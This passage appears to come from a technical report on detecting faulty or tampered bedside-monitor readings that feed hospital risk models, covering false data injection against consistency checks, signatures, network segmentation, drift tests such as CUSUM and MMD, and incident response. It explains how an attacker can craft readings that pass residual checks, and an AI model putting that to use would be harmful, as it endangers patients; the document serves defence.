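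Control samples also cannot reveal a change made after the analyser has finished, as in the California demonstration. Only a routine comparison of the laboratory's own results with the copies in the EHR would catch such a change.

### Errors that leave a consistency check unchanged

More sensors make accidental errors easier to find, but there is a mathematical limit to how much they help against an attacker. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved it for the meters that power companies use to monitor their networks. The check they studied uses a linear model:

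z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of true quantities, H describes how each reading depends on those quantities, and e is measurement error. The computer finds x̂, the estimate of x that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. If the residual is larger than a set limit, the computer flags the readings as bad.

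Suppose an attacker adds a list of errors, a, to the readings and chooses them so that a = Hc, where c is the change they want in the estimate. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

z + a − H(x̂ + c) = (z − Hx̂) + (a − Hc) = z − Hx̂

The residual is unchanged, so if the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too. The attacker has replaced the true state with a different but equally consistent one.

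Suppose, for example, that there are three measurements of one patient's heart rate, including one from an arterial line, a thin tube that measures pressure inside an artery. The best estimate is their average.

| | Heart tracing | Oximeter | Arterial line | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 134 | 135 | 136 | 135 | −1, 0, +1 |
| All three lowered by 55 | 79 | 80 | 81 | 80 | −1, 0, +1 |
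| Only the first two lowered | 79 | 80 | 136 | 98.3 | −19.3, −18.3, +37.7 |

In the second row, a dangerously fast heart rate appears normal and the residuals have not changed. In the third, the arterial line reveals the attack because the attacker could not alter its reading. A protected reading has an error of zero, so its row of H multiplied by c must also be zero for the residuals to stay the same. That row is 1 here, so c = 0, and the attacker can't change the estimate without changing the residuals.

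If several quantities are unknown, the hospital would need enough protected readings to calculate all of them. *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation*, a reply to Liu and colleagues, showed that protecting such a set of measurements is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks.

Liu and colleagues also proved that with m readings and n unknowns, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 readings can always construct an undetectable error. For the three heart rates, which all measure one unknown, the formula gives 3 − 1 + 1, or all three readings. Most ward patients have only one oxygen saturation sensor, so controlling that one reading is enough. An attacker can sometimes succeed with fewer readings than the formula gives. In a simulated power network with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed only 10 well-chosen meters to set one quantity to a chosen false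 value.

The theorem fits a power network better than a patient. An attacker has to know H, which engineers can calculate from the layout of the power lines, but nobody has an exact linear model of the body. A perfect match is therefore harder for an attacker to calculate. It is also less necessary, because a medical check has to tolerate large natural variation. The proof also covers only checks based on this residual, and a nurse who sees a patient struggling to breathe has information that is not in z.

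A second measurement therefore has to be out of the attacker's reach as well as accurate. A blood gas result read directly from the analyser's screen can expose a false oximeter reading. But if both results reach the EHR through an interface engine that the attacker controls, they are no longer independent.

### Signatures, inventories and network checks

Security checks examine the device and the route a reading takes, not the patient.

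| Check | What it can find or stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Device inventory | Unknown or recalled devices | A listed monitor with altered software |
| Signed software | Program files from anyone but the manufacturer | Flaws in the manufacturer's own software |
| Signed messages | False senders and changes on the way | A false reading made inside the monitor |
| Network monitoring | Connections to unfamiliar addresses | A wrong number in an ordinary message |
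| Network separation | Access from other parts of the network | Someone at the bedside or in control of the gateway |

An inventory should record each device's maker, model, software version and location. A name alone is not enough, because the Contec monitor was also sold as the Epsimed MN-120. Hospitals don't always know what is connected to their networks. *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claroty found game consoles, streaming sticks and Tesla cars on hospital and industrial networks, despite the barriers meant to separate equipment.

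A digital signature is a code that a sender calculates from a message with a secret key and the receiver checks with a matching public key. If someone changes a reading from 93% to 96% in transit, the code no longer matches the message and the receiver can reject it. The same method lets a monitor refuse software that the manufacturer did not sign, a check that was missing from the Contec function CISA examined. The signed part of a message should include the time and a serial number, or an attacker could resend an old, correctly signed reading.

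A signature proves which device sent a reading but doesn't prove that the reading is correct. A monitor with altered software still has its keys, so it can sign a wrong number just as it can encrypt one. If an old monitor can't sign its readings and the gateway signs them instead, the signature doesn't protect them between the monitor and the gateway.

Network monitoring suits medical devices because most of them do the same few things every day. A program that learned a patient monitor's usual connections could have detected a Contec monitor trying to reach an address outside the hospital. It would probably miss a monitor that added 3 percentage points to each oxygen saturation reading but still sent its usual messages to its usual gateway.

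Many hospitals also have devices that can no longer receive updates. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven in Belgium advises changing everything around them (Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*). A hospital can put such monitors on a separate part of the network and let them communicate only with their gateway. Readings still flow to the record, but an attacker on an office computer can't reach the monitors directly. Italy's national cancer institute uses a finer version called microsegmentation, which divides the network into many small zones so that care can continue if an attacker gets into one (Zorz (2026), in *Yes, but securely*).

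Preuveneers also warns that clinical staff work around security controls that get in their way. Ward computers, for example, often stay logged in for a whole shift. A strict check can also harm patients. If it rejects a correct reading because a monitor's key has expired, the risk model lacks that value and may substitute a normal one. Staff should therefore see the rejected reading, marked as unverified, with a request to repeat the measurement by hand.

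## Detecting shifts in inputs, scores and patient outcomes

Comparing monitors with blood tests takes staff time and extra samples. Statistical monitoring uses data that the hospital already stores, so it can run every day on every device. A program compares recent patients with patients from a reference period and warns staff if the difference exceeds a set limit. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes three things the program can compare: the data going into a model, the scores coming out and, once the hospital knows the patients' outcomes, the model's accuracy.

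### One measurement at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the distribution of one measurement in two groups of readings. For every value z, the program calculates the share of readings at or below z in each group. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

Here F₁(z) is the share in the reference period and F₂(z) is the recent share.

Suppose saturation readings follow a bell curve with an average of 95% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and every monitor then starts to read 3 points high. About 69% of readings were 96% or lower in the reference period, but only 31% are after the fault. This gap of 38 percentage points is the largest between the two groups at any saturation value. With a large reference group and 50 recent patients, chance would produce a gap above about 19 percentage points only 5% of the time, so the test would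 detect this fault easily.

As with the blood-test comparisons, the readings need to be independent, so the hospital should use one per patient.

A model with 40 inputs needs 40 of these tests. At the 5% level, about two would raise a false alarm on a day when no input had shifted. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/40, or 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 5% at most, but it makes each test less likely to detect a real shift.

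### Several measurements together

Very ill patients often have both a fast pulse and fast breathing. If an interface fault attached one patient's pulse to another patient's breathing rate, the distribution of each measurement would stay the same, and separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests would not detect the fault. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect it because it compares the joint distribution of the measurements.

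The program first calculates how similar any two patients are:

similarity = e^(−d²/s)

Here d is the distance between their measurements and s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical patients have a similarity of 1, and very different patients have one close to 0. The program then calculates

MMD² = (average similarity within the reference group) + (average similarity within the recent group) − 2 × (average similarity between the groups)

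If the two groups come from the same distribution, a recent patient resembles a reference patient, on average, as much as they resemble another recent patient, and the result is about zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within each group and 0.45 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30. To check whether chance could explain this, the program shuffles all the patients into two random groups many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original.

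MMD is more general than separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with the Bonferroni correction, but it does not always work better. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared the two approaches on simulated shifts in collections of small images and were surprised that the separate tests did about as well as MMD.

### False alarms in daily use

A test that works once may be a nuisance when it runs every day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with 14 features from American census data. One of the methods was the population stability index, which sorts readings into ten bands and compares the share in each band with the reference. Another, called adversarial validation, trains a program to tell recent records from reference records and raises an alarm if it succeeds. Nothing had changed in the data, so every alarm was false:

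| Method | Days with a false alarm, 50 records a day | 100 a day | 200 a day | 300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

The stability index fails on small samples because the count in each band varies too much by chance. With 50 records in ten bands, each band should hold about five, but will often hold three or eight. A single ward rarely admits 200 patients a day, so it would need another method or a longer window.

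A test that rarely raises false alarms is still not useful if it misses real shifts. When Singh gradually added up to 20 years to everyone's age, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days and adversarial validation on up to 46%. MMD detected almost nothing with its default settings, perhaps because the other 13 features masked the change in age. A faulty type of sensor would also change only one or two of a model's inputs.

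Singh's low false-alarm counts for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test call for some caution. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days, but Singh reports false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it. The software may have applied a correction in both cases.

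### Comparing the scores

A hospital can also run these tests on the risk scores, a method usually called black box shift detection. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works even if the vendor keeps the model secret. It tests one number per patient instead of dozens of inputs, and it responds mainly to changes that affect the score.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model that finds pneumonia in 0.1% of patients in August and 5% in January. Since the model is the same, the patients or their data must have changed. Lipton and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the distribution of predictions changes if and only if the frequency of the disease changes. The most important condition is that the disease produces the same measurements as before.

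A biased monitor breaks that condition. Suppose a model sends alerts for 80% of patients with sepsis and 10% of the others. If 5% of patients have sepsis, the overall alert rate is

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 13.5%

If the alert rate falls to 10.7%, the same equation gives a sepsis rate of 1%. But monitors that read too high could cause the same fall while 5% of patients still have sepsis, by lowering the alert rates to 65% among patients with sepsis and 7.8% among those without it. The test would correctly detect that the scores had changed, but anyone who relied on the equation would wrongly conclude that fewer patients had sepsis.

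In the experiments on images, comparing outputs was the best method overall. With 1,000 recent images, Rabanser and colleagues detected 70% of the simulated shifts from the outputs and 54% from the raw inputs. In some tests, they altered between 10% and 100% of the images to mislead the model, and they detected 83% of these shifts with 1,000 images. This result is encouraging for detecting an attack on many patients at once. But they do not offer the method as a defence against the worst attacks, because an attacker can change the inputs without changing the tested distribution.

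Some shifts are harmless. In one test, the recent images showed objects from new angles, and the program correctly detected a shift, although the model was as accurate as before.

### The cumulative sum chart

The tests so far look at one batch of data at a time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small differences from day to day, so it can find a modest bias that no single day would reveal. Each day, the program calculates

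Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

Here zₜ is the difference between the day's average and the expected average, in standard errors. The allowance k is the amount of difference the chart ignores each day. S starts at zero, cannot go below zero, and triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit, h. A second chart with the signs reversed detects readings that are too low.

Suppose k is 0.5, a common choice, and the first four daily differences are 0.9, 1.4, −0.2 and 1.6 standard errors. The chart's running total is then 0.4, 1.3, 0.6 and 1.7 on those days. No single difference is unusual, but the total will keep growing if the readings stay high.

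Suppose a ward measures 36 patients a day, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The daily average then has a standard error of 3/√36, or 0.5 points. The table uses a standard approximation for the waiting time, with k = 0.5 and h = 5:

| Bias on every monitor | Bias in standard errors | Average daily change before the zero limit | Average days to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.5 | 940 |
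| 0.1 points | 0.2 | −0.3 | 200 |
| 0.2 points | 0.4 | −0.1 | 60 |
| 0.5 points | 1.0 | +0.5 | 10 |
| 1 point | 2.0 | +1.5 | 4 |

A bias of 0.5 points pushes the chart steadily upwards. A bias of 0.1 or 0.2 points is smaller than the allowance, so the chart falls back towards zero on average and raises an alarm only when several days in a row happen to be high. A larger allowance makes such alarms much rarer. With k = 1, a bias of 0.2 points would go undetected for about six years on average, though false alarms would almost disappear.

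The formula assumes that the hospital knows the correct average and that this average stays the same, but neither is quite true of patients. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* points out that control charts came from manufacturing, where the data are much more uniform. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) developed a version that keeps estimating the model's normal performance from earlier patients and recalculates the alarm limit as conditions change.

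### One biased monitor among fifty

These methods work best when a fault affects every patient. Suppose instead that one of a hospital's 50 monitors reads 2 points high, and that readings from different patients have a standard deviation of 3 points. The earlier sample-size formula, n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ², also gives the number of independent patients needed to detect this fault.

If the hospital tests the faulty monitor alone and knows what its patients' average should be, δ is 2. That gives n = 7.84 × 9 / 4, or about 18 patients.

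If the hospital pools the readings from all 50 monitors, the fault raises the overall average by only 2/50, or 0.04 points. The number of readings needed becomes 7.84 × 9 / 0.0016, which is 44,100. Because the bias is 50 times smaller, the required sample is 50², or 2,500, times larger.

The hospital does not know in advance which monitor is faulty, so it has to test all of them. With the Bonferroni correction, the significance level for each monitor is 0.05/50, or 0.001, and 3.29 replaces 1.96 in the formula. This raises the number from 18 to about 39 patients per monitor. If each monitor has a new patient every two days, the hospital as a whole measures 25 new patients a day:

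| Test | Difference to detect | Patients needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty monitor alone | 2 points | 18 | 5 weeks |
| Each of the 50 monitors | 2 points | 39 per monitor | 11 weeks |
| All monitors pooled | 0.04 points | 44,100 | Nearly 5 years |

Even five years of pooled data would not be conclusive, because an influenza season could easily change the average by more than 0.04 points.

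A separate CUSUM chart for each monitor would detect the fault faster. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the faulty monitor's chart would raise an alarm after about 21 patients on average, or six weeks. The 50 charts together would raise a false alarm about every five weeks. Staff could check each alarm with the bench test described earlier, or the hospital could raise h, which would make false alarms less frequent but delay detection of the faulty monitor.

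In experiments on images, shifts were also harder to detect when they affected fewer of the images. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift 84% of the time with 1,000 images when it affected every image, but 54% of the time when it affected one in ten. The fault here affects an even smaller share, one reading in 50.

### Telling a faulty monitor from a sicker ward

Tests on single monitors require each reading to be recorded with the identity of the device that took it. A bed number is a poor substitute because staff move monitors between beds and swap probes between monitors. The record should include the monitor, the probe if it has its own serial number, the software version and the time.

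Records of this kind are not yet routine. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record for every use of a medical AI model. Its nine fields include the model's version, its inputs, its output and, where possible, the patient's outcome. No field is specifically for the device that produced each input, so a hospital would have to include the device in the inputs field.

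A monitor can look faulty because of where it is used. Suppose oxygen saturation averages 96% across the hospital but 94% on the respiratory ward. An accurate monitor on that ward would appear to read 2 points low, while one that reads 2 points high would average 96% and look normal. A program should therefore compare monitors within a ward, or adjust for each patient's age, illness and oxygen treatment.

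That adjustment fails if one monitor always stays beside the sickest patients, because no calculation can then separate the monitor's bias from the patients' illness. Rotating monitors between beds helps. A software update that biased every monitor on the ward in the same way would also leave no difference between them, so only an outside reference could reveal the bias.

Treatment can also hide a monitor's bias. Nurses often adjust a patient's oxygen until the monitor shows a target saturation. If the monitor reads 2 points high, they may reduce the oxygen until the display returns to the target. The monitor's average reading would then look normal while patients' true saturation was below the target. Comparing how much oxygen similar patients receive might reveal the bias.

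Comparing one patient's readings before and after a move to a different monitor avoids some of these problems. If the differences between these readings normally have a standard deviation of 2 points, about 8 moves would be enough to detect a 2-point bias. However, patients often move because they are getting better or worse, so the fairest comparison is to swap monitors briefly without moving the patient.

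### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest hospital study of shift detection discussed here. It used the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. The researchers trained a model on data up to 2018 to predict death in hospital within the next two weeks, then simulated its use on the records from 2019 and 2020.

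Their detector did not require data on which patients had died. It passed the patients' data through the model and used MMD to compare the resulting predictions with those for a reference group. The researchers chose this combination after testing several methods on artificial changes, such as added random noise and swapped features. They repeated the test every day on the latest 14 days of data, close to the average length of stay. The best settings for deciding when to retrain were about 1,000 hospital stays per test and a significance level of 0.01.

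| Change | Did the detector find a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients under 65 | Yes, and a larger one in younger groups |
| Patients from nursing homes or acute care | Yes |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Fewer BNP and D-dimer blood tests at one hospital | Yes |
| More sensitive troponin test at two hospitals | No |
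| Men compared with women | No |
| Covid-19 pandemic as a whole | No |
| April 2020, in the first wave | Yes |

The results most relevant to faulty devices are those for BNP and troponin, which are blood tests for heart problems, and D-dimer, a test for clots. The detector flagged a change in how often doctors ordered a test but missed a change in the test itself. The new troponin test may have had little effect on this model's predictions, in which case missing the change did no harm. But the result shows that a hospital can replace an instrument without the detector flagging it.

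Some of the shifts it did find were followed by worse model performance. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

Retraining the model when the detector found a shift worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version updated the model every 120 days, using the previous 60 days of data. The paper reports that this raised AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving the model unchanged. That figure is hard to believe. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, which is close to chance. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the patient groups for which the paper gives figures. An improvement is plausible, but the reported size may be a misprint. As an earlier section explained, retraining helps only if the new readings are accurate.

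None of these shifts involved tampering, and the researchers did not test a deliberately biased device. Their model used laboratory results, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data, but no readings from bedside monitors. A ward that discharged 25 patients a day would need 40 days to collect 1,000 stays, so the method suits a group of hospitals better than a single ward.

### Alarms in working health systems

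Clalit, a health service in Israel, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients with chronic illness will need hospital care in the next year, so that nurses can contact them first. Noori and colleagues report that Clalit switched to a new test kit for one of these inputs, the blood enzyme lactate dehydrogenase, in March 2023. Clalit's routine monitoring detected a shift in that input about three months later.

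Part of the delay probably arose because the model used each patient's last value, so a result from the old kit stayed in place until the patient had another test. The distribution continued to shift for 18 months. By then, without a correction, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than 1 percentage point. These errors would have been small because the model gave the enzyme little weight.

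A pilot in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland, produced what may have been a false alarm. Researchers used a CUSUM chart to follow the difference in AUROC between men and women for a model that predicts circulatory failure. The chart briefly reached 0.231, just above its limit of 0.225, and then fell. The pilot had only 212 patients, and the researchers think the peak reflected small numbers in some of the 18-day periods.

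Stored records from the same pilot showed a more serious fault that no alarm had caught. In patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since the last blood test rose from under 2 hours to over 22. Because of the selective measurement described earlier, the model treated a lack of recent tests as a sign of lower risk. An earlier test of the model had shown only a minor effect because it left out the times when these measurements were missing. Clinicians at the bedside could not see the problem, and the researchers found it only because they had stored the age of each input with the score.

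*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* recommends trying a detector on past shifts before using it live. A hospital could also test the detector on an artificial fault by adding 2 points to one monitor's stored readings and counting the days until an alarm. Running the detector on the unaltered readings would show how many false alarms to expect. Few hospitals may be ready for this work. Okunola says in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that regulators encourage monitoring without specifying methods, and that many health systems lack the expertise and equipment.

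### Comparing predicted and actual outcomes

Patient outcomes are the final test of whether a score is right. The simplest check is to add up the predicted risks to get the expected number of events, then compare it with the number observed. If 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 5%, the hospital should expect about 50 events. If 75 occur, the ratio of observed to expected events is 1.5 and the model is underestimating risk. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation of the count is about 7.

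The same comparison within risk bands shows whether the model is well calibrated for both low-risk and high-risk patients. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury in which discrimination stayed stable while calibration worsened.

Tracking patient outcomes is a slow way to find a faulty monitor. In the logistic model used earlier, a monitor that reads 3 points high turns a correct risk of 5% into 2.8%. If every monitor had this fault, the model would predict about 28 events among 1,000 patients but 50 would occur, a difference that is easy to notice. If only one monitor in 50 had it, the model would predict 49.6 events, too close to 50 to reveal the fault. Detecting the fault from the outcomes of that monitor's patients alone would take about 530 patients, compared with 8 if the hospital checked its saturation readings against a known average. Most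 patients do not have the event, so each outcome provides little information.

Outcomes also take time to arrive. For a model that predicts survival at 30 days, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring how well it predicts survival at 5 days. This shortens the delay, but deaths within 5 days are even rarer.

The results can be hard to interpret, as a risk score used across the US Veterans Health Administration shows. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines this score, which predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than 5 million veterans a year. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were admitted or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives.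 Several inputs had also shifted, mostly during the pandemic, including pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and use of telehealth.

The model identified about 48% of these patients in both years, but the outcome became rarer, falling from 3.8% of veterans to 3.0%. That change alone would lower the 18.3% figure to about 14.5%, which accounts for almost the whole fall. Retraining the model without the inputs that had shifted made no difference. Someone who saw the shift in pulse readings alongside the fall in accuracy might have blamed the monitors.

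### When treatment makes a model look wrong

A good risk model should lead staff to prevent some of the events it predicts, but those patients then count as false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would develop septic shock without extra treatment, and a model sends alerts for 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. If treatment prevents shock in 60 of the 80, the number of false alarms rises from 70 to 130.

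| | Without extra treatment | As recorded after treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who develop shock | 100 | 40 |
| Of these, patients with an alert | 80 | 20 |
| Share of cases the model found | 80% | 50% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 53% | 13% |

The model is the same in both columns. A hospital that looked only at the second column might switch the model off, and 60 patients would lose the benefit.

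In simulations, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, found that models appeared to perform worse when they prevented more harm. When the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed share of cases found was wrong by about 40% of its true value, and the observed share of alerts that were correct was wrong by about 65%.

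Good results after a model comes into use can also mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is not useful for deciding on treatment. Higher accuracy does not prove benefit either, because if doctors withhold treatment from patients predicted to do poorly and those patients die, the prediction looks correct.

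Hospitals have several ways to correct for treatment, each with a drawback. They could hide the score for randomly chosen patients, which would give a fair comparison but might deny those patients care. Or they could monitor only untreated patients. Feng and colleagues showed that this can work if the monitoring program checks calibration at each level of predicted risk. This method also requires either that the score and other recorded facts explain who gets treated, or that any remaining difference between treated and untreated patients stays constant. When they applied their CUSUM chart to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, the chart raised an alarm during the covid-19 pandemic. But detection takes longer if doctors trust a model so much that they treat almost every high-risk patient, because few untreated ones remain to monitor.

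Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the model prevented and put them back into the calculation. In the example, it prevented 60 events among 1,000 patients, or 0.06 per patient, and 15% of patients had an alert. The corrected share of correct alerts is

20/150 + 0.06/0.15 = 0.133 + 0.40 = 53%

This recovers the true figure, but only because the example states how many events treatment prevented. On a real ward, someone would have to estimate that number from patients who differ in many other ways. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not suit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

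Successful treatment can also hide the error caused by false readings. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a correct risk of 10%, but every monitor reads 3 points high, so the model gives each patient a risk of 5.7%. The expected number of events is then 57 instead of 100. If better care on the ward prevents 43 of the 100 events, the hospital will observe 57, and the model will appear calibrated.

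## Finding the cause, responding, and who is responsible

Statistical monitoring can show that a hospital's readings or scores have changed, but not why. The cause could be a worn probe, a software update, new diagnosis codes, a different mix of patients or an intruder.

### Separating the possible causes

| Cause | How it usually starts | What it affects | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
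| Worn sensor | Gradually | One probe | The error follows the probe to another monitor |
| Software update | On the day of installation | Devices with that version | Devices with the old version read correctly |
| Coding change | On the day the hospital adopts the codes | Diagnoses, but not vital signs | Scores recover when staff translate the new codes into the old ones |
| New patient population | With a season, a merger or a new ward | Many measurements at once | Independent measurements agree with the monitors |
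| Tampering | At any time | Anything from one patient to every device | Software or stored readings differ from a trusted copy |

Timing is easy to check but proves little by itself. Suppose a hospital makes 12 changes a month to its devices and software, on random days. When a shift begins, there is about a 56% chance that at least one change happened that day or the day before, even if none of them caused the shift.

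Which monitors have the error is better evidence. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 50 monitors have a new software version, and all 8 monitors that read high are among them. If the version made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 4,300. The hospital should still check that it didn't update one ward first, since that ward's patients may be different. The pattern would also fit an attacker who exploited a flaw in the new version. To rule that out, a technician can copy the program from a monitor and compare it with the manufacturer's original.

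Swapping parts narrows the search further. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 93% but the record shows 96%. A technician tries the suspect monitor and a trusted one, each with both probes:

| Combination | Screen if the monitor is faulty | Screen if the probe is faulty | Screen if the number changes after the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect monitor, its own probe | 96% | 96% | 93% |
| Suspect monitor, trusted probe | 96% | 93% | 93% |
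| Trusted monitor, suspect probe | 93% | 96% | 93% |
| Trusted monitor, its own probe | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The technician should finish by repeating the first combination, because the patient's saturation may have changed in the meantime. If every combination shows 96% while an arterial blood test shows 93%, the monitors may share a software fault, or dark skin or poor circulation may be affecting the readings.

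If the screens are right and the record is wrong, the stored copies can show where the number changed. If a reading is 93% in the monitor's log and at the gateway but 96% in the EHR, it changed somewhere between the gateway and the EHR. This only works if the clocks agree. If the monitor's clock is four minutes fast, correct readings will seem altered whenever the patient's saturation is rising or falling. An intruder who controls a monitor may also be able to change its log, so a copy on a separate computer is better evidence.

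Security records can show who logged in, which computers connected to the monitor and when someone last changed the interface engine's settings. An unexplained connection shortly before the shift is a strong reason to suspect tampering. A clean record is weaker evidence against it, because some devices keep almost no logs. A hospital should treat tampering as a serious possibility if the software doesn't match the original or the other checks find no ordinary cause.

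### The sepsis model at Beth Israel Deaconess

The failure of one sepsis model shows how hard it can be to settle on a cause, even with years of data. Halamka and Cerrato's *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* describes an experiment in which the health news site STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built models to predict sepsis, death and length of stay. They tested the models at three-year intervals on 40,000 intensive care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The sepsis model, trained on data from 2008 to 2010, started with an AUROC of 0.73 but fell below 0.60 by the end of 2015. It was predicting sepsis in patients who never developed it and missing others who became seriously ill.

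Halamka and Cerrato give two reasons. In 2015 the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which changed the codes for several sepsis risk factors. It also acquired other hospitals, including Lahey Health in 2019, which brought in many suburban patients.

The dates don't fully support this explanation. American hospitals switched codes on 1 October 2015, so the new codes could have affected only the last three months of the decline to below 0.60. The Lahey merger came more than three years later. Both may well have reduced the model's performance further, but something else probably started the decline, such as a change in treatment or in how doctors recorded sepsis. Translating the new codes into the old ones and rerunning the model would show how much the codes mattered. Testing the model only on patients from the original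 hospital would show how much the mergers mattered.

Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor quoted in the article, suggested giving such models a maintenance schedule, such as retraining every eight months. That would suit slow changes in patients or clinical practice.

### The UK working group on drift

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), convened an expert group to work out when a change in a model or its data needs action. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report its conclusions. The group uses "drift" broadly, for changes in the data as well as in the model's performance, and divides it into three kinds:

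| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The distribution of the inputs | A software update alters a scanner's images |
| Target drift | How often the outcome occurs, or how staff label it | A hospital uses a different definition of sepsis |
| Concept drift | The relationship between the inputs and the outcome | A hospital moves to the new ICD codes |

The scanner example comes from a real case in which an update to mammography equipment tripled the rate at which an AI system recalled women for further tests, although nobody had changed the AI. The remedy was to set new decision thresholds for the equipment's new software version.

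A biased monitor causes two kinds of drift. It changes the distribution of recorded saturation, which is covariate drift. It also changes the risk associated with a given reading, which is concept drift. For example, a recorded 96% now belongs to a patient with a true saturation of 93%, so it carries a higher risk than before. The group accepts that one cause can produce several kinds of drift, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to work out how much each contributes.

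It recommends checking first whether performance has fallen, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and then how staff label the outcome. This order is sensible for slow changes. For a suspected device fault, it would be safer to check the measurements first, because confirming a fall in performance can take hundreds of patients.

Whether to act on drift depends on its speed, size, cause and potential harm. The group regards a change over 5 to 10 years as gradual and one over days or weeks as abrupt. Size could mean the fall in AUROC, the worsening of calibration or the number of patients whose care would change. Hospitals and manufacturers should set a warning level and an action level in advance. A sudden, large drift in a diagnostic or triage system may justify suspending it, investigating urgently and telling the authorities. A small, gradual drift may need only closer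 monitoring and recalibration at the next routine update.

The group gives no universal numbers for these limits because, it argues, hospitals can tolerate far fewer missed cases from a triage system than false alarms from a screening system. Each hospital therefore has to make the hardest decision, which is where to set its own limits.

### Responding in order

Once a fault or an attack seems likely, staff should first repeat current patients' measurements with equipment that shares nothing with the suspect device. If monitors may be reading oxygen saturation 3 percentage points high, the most urgent patients on the usual NEWS2 scale are those showing 92–94%. Their true saturation may be 89–91%, which scores 3 points and calls for an urgent review whatever their total score. Next are patients showing 95–98% with a total score of 3 to 6, because one or two missing points could put them in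 a higher response group.

The hospital should then isolate the source. For a single monitor, this means replacing it, labelling it and leaving it unaltered. Switching it off may erase evidence in its memory, so security staff should decide when to do that. Disconnecting a gateway or interface engine cuts off the readings of every connected patient, so nurses need to be ready to enter them by hand.

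On the same day, someone should stop automatic retraining and save a copy of the current model and its data. The monitoring program must also not use the faulty period as its new reference.

Staff should mark the affected readings, keep the original values, and record the device, the dates and the reason. The suspect period starts when someone last confirmed that the device was accurate, which may be weeks before anybody noticed a problem. Risk models need to treat marked readings as unknown, not as normal.

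Next, the hospital should recompute past scores to find the patients who should have had an alert. If every monitor read 3 points high, the earlier logistic model would have missed patients whose recorded risk was between about 4.6% and 8%. A clinician should review those still in hospital first, then those who have gone home. If an attacker chose the false readings, the hospital can't correct them by subtracting a constant. It can instead calculate each score with the lowest saturation the patient could plausibly have had, which will produce a longer list of patients to review.

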